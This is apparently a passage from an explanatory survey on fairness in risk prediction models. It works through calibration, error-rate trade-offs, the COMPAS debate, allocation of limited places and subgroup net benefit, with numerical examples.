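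Loi and Heitz's main example is a film recommender whose scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Ann and Bob each gain one unit from watching a film they like and lose one from a film they dislike. If the true probability of liking a film is *p*, the expected gain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so they should watch whenever *p* is above 50%. Ann can follow this rule by trusting her scores. Bob trusts his scores too, but because they are miscalibrated, he watches some films he should skip and skips some he should watch. He does worse because he is a man, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the recommender discriminates against men.

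Equal error rates wouldn't protect Bob, because the harm from a mistaken recommendation depends on his true chance of liking the film. He loses 0.8 units on average if that chance is 10%, but only 0.2 if it is 40%. The same reasoning applies to patients who use a predicted risk to decide for themselves whether to take a drug, and it is a strong argument for requiring calibration in every group for such predictions. As with treatment thresholds, errors in Bob's score don't harm him if it stays on the correct side of 50%.

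### How a calibrated model can be unfair

Good calibration in a group doesn't show that a model treats the group fairly. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people have a true risk of 5% and half have 25%, but the model gives everyone 15%. It predicts 150 events and 150 occur, so O/E is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. The calibration plot is a single point on the diagonal, and the slope can't be calculated because all the scores are the same. If people need a predicted risk of at least 20% to get help, nobody gets it, although 500 people have a true risk of 25% and 125 of them will have the event.

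Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of model to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in particular neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to avoid black customers can score applicants by postal area alone. If black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both. Creditworthy black applicants in high-default areas still get no loan, because the bank has ignored their incomes and credit histories. A developer who leaves out useful predictors can produce the same result by accident.

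When places are limited, a group can get almost none of them if the model is worse at distinguishing its members' risks. Suppose a second group of 1,000 has the same true risks, but the model can distinguish its members and predicts a risk of either 5% or 25% for each. If there are 500 places, they all go to the second group's high-risk members. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study this problem in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* and compare ways to share the places. The table applies three of these to the example.

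| Rule | Places for the 15% group | Places for the other group | People reached who would have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0 | 500 | 125 |
| Same share of each group | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| Same share of the people in each group who would have the event | 312 | 188 | 94 |

The last rule, equal opportunity, gives most of the places to the group for which the model has the least information. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that there is no bound on how much this rule can reduce the number of people reached. They propose a milder version that counts only the events that could be covered in each group if that group received every place. In this example, the milder version splits the places evenly. Better data on the first group would remove the need to choose between reaching more people and sharing places more evenly.

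Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, therefore ask for both similar calibration in every group and a similar ability to rank people within each group. In the example, the c-statistic is 0.50 for the first group and about 0.70 for the second, so comparing them would reveal the problem. However, a lower c-statistic doesn't prove that the model is worse for a group, because people in that group may have more similar risks.

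### Why equal predictive values and equal error rates conflict

Critics of COMPAS compared error rates instead of calibration. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the event whom the model flags as high-risk. The miss rate is the share of people with the event whom it doesn't flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event. Chouldechova shows that these three quantities and a group's event rate *m* are related, so that any three of them determine the fourth.

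In a group of *N* people, mN have the event, and the model flags (1 − miss rate) × mN of them. These people are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged wrongly. Dividing the number flagged wrongly by the (1 − m)N people without the event gives

FPR = [m/(1 − m)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a model has a predictive value of 50% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with event rates of 20% and 10%. In the first group, the model correctly flags 140 people and wrongly flags 140 of the 800 without the event, a false-positive rate of 17.5%. In the second, it correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 70 of the 900 without the event, a rate of 7.8%. Raising the second group's false-positive rate to 17.5% without changing its miss rate would lower its predictive value to 31%.

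*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended. But the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. That difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants if predictive values and miss rates were equal across the two groups. Unequal policing could distort all of these figures.

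Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the event get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal event rates or the model predicts perfectly. To see why, let *a* be the average score of people with the event and *b* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its event rate, so

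m = ma + (1 − m)b.

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of *m*. That is possible only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can approximately hold only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds.

Calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates despite these results. People often assume otherwise, which Petersen and colleagues call a misconception. Suppose the model gives 280 people in the 20% group a score of 50% and the other 720 a score of 8.3%. In the 10% group, it gives about 228 people a score of 30.8% and the rest 3.9%. These scores can be calibrated in both groups while a single 20% threshold gives each group a miss rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 17.5%. Only the predictive values differ. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility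 in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when such scores exist and use them to remove the error-rate gaps in COMPAS while keeping it calibrated.

Predictive values usually differ between groups even when the scores are ideal. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that applying one threshold to everyone's true probabilities generally produces this difference, because people above the threshold may score further above it in one group than in another.

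### How much unfairness a model must contain

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* replaces these all-or-nothing results with amounts. Let C be the difference in event rates between two groups at the same score, and B the difference in their average scores among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages that count most where the two groups are both well represented. If the model is calibrated for the population as a whole, then

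C + B = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

The term in brackets is group 1's share of the people with the event minus its share of the people without it. For two groups of equal size with event rates of 20% and 10%, it is 0.196.

| Scores | Mean squared error | C | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for everyone | 0.1275 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| 20% for one group, 10% for the other | 0.1250 | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |

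Correcting the under-prediction in the first row replaces nearly all of it with a difference in scores between people with the same outcome. Only a more accurate model reduces the total of these two kinds of unfairness. In experiments on COMPAS, methods that reduced one kind tended to increase the other, and they increased the total when they made the model less accurate.

The identity doesn't determine which kind of unfairness is worse, and its terms can cancel. With under-recorded outcomes, it describes only the recorded ones.

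### The case for and against equal error rates

Supporters of equal error rates argue that people who behave the same way should have the same chance of being misclassified. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants classified as high-risk the longest permitted sentence and others the shortest. Under this policy, among people who wouldn't reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences is the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences.

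Loi and Heitz agree that error rates can be the right standard. They imagine a judge who uses different thresholds for men and women so that people who wouldn't reoffend have the same chance of staying in prison. The "high-risk" label then corresponds to different risks of reoffending for men and women, but neither sex is worse off on their measure of harm, so they find no discrimination. This conclusion depends on averaging harm only over people who wouldn't reoffend. If both of the earlier groups have a false-positive rate of 17.5%, the judge wrongly detains 140 of every 1,000 people in one and about 158 in the other.

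Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on everyone's risk, including that of people far from the threshold. In the Broward County data, with a detention threshold of 25%, equal false-positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They give these figures the other way round, but their explanation fits only this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants at a lower risk than black defendants they release. Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalised the rates by discarding information about black defendants until the c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Equal error rates are a poor test on their own because a model can achieve them by getting worse. They can also miss under-prediction. If a model gives everyone a predicted risk of 15%, error rates are equal at any threshold, although the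 group with a 20% event rate has an O/E of 1.33.

Pfohl and colleagues tested such constraints on models that guide the use of statins, which lower cholesterol. Training models to equalise error rates or other performance measures across groups typically gave no group a higher net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. The researchers assumed that errors in the recorded outcome didn't differ between groups and that any number of patients could be treated.

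### Measuring the benefit to each group

Another approach is to measure how much good the model does for each group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt net benefit for this purpose. Ordinary net benefit is zero for any group that gets no treatment, however ill its members are. Their version starts from the share of the group without the event and adds what treatment achieves:

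1 − m + (λ/N) × [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)].

TP and FP are the numbers of people treated correctly and wrongly, *t* is the threshold that balances benefit against harm, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. Both *t* and λ can differ between groups, so the measure allows for people at equal risk to benefit differently from treatment.

They applied it to models that choose people for a diabetes prevention programme, using data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The threshold was 15%, and λ was 0.58 for every ethnic group. With no programme, the Asian group scored 9,380 per 10,000 people and the white group 9,801. A model that included ethnicity raised these scores to 9,435 and 9,808. A model without ethnicity under-predicted risk for Asian people, which reduced their benefit by 32 units (95% interval 16 to 49), more than half of the 55 they could have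 gained.

This is better evidence of harm than an O/E above 1, because it counts only errors that change who gets help. But a smaller gap between groups isn't enough to show fairness. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between the Asian and white groups, but it left both worse off than having no programme.

Missing outcomes still distort this measure. If the records hold only 100 of the minority group's 140 events, the group's starting value is 0.90 instead of 0.86, so the group looks healthier than it is. Treated people whose events weren't recorded also count as wrongly treated, which makes helping the group look less worthwhile.
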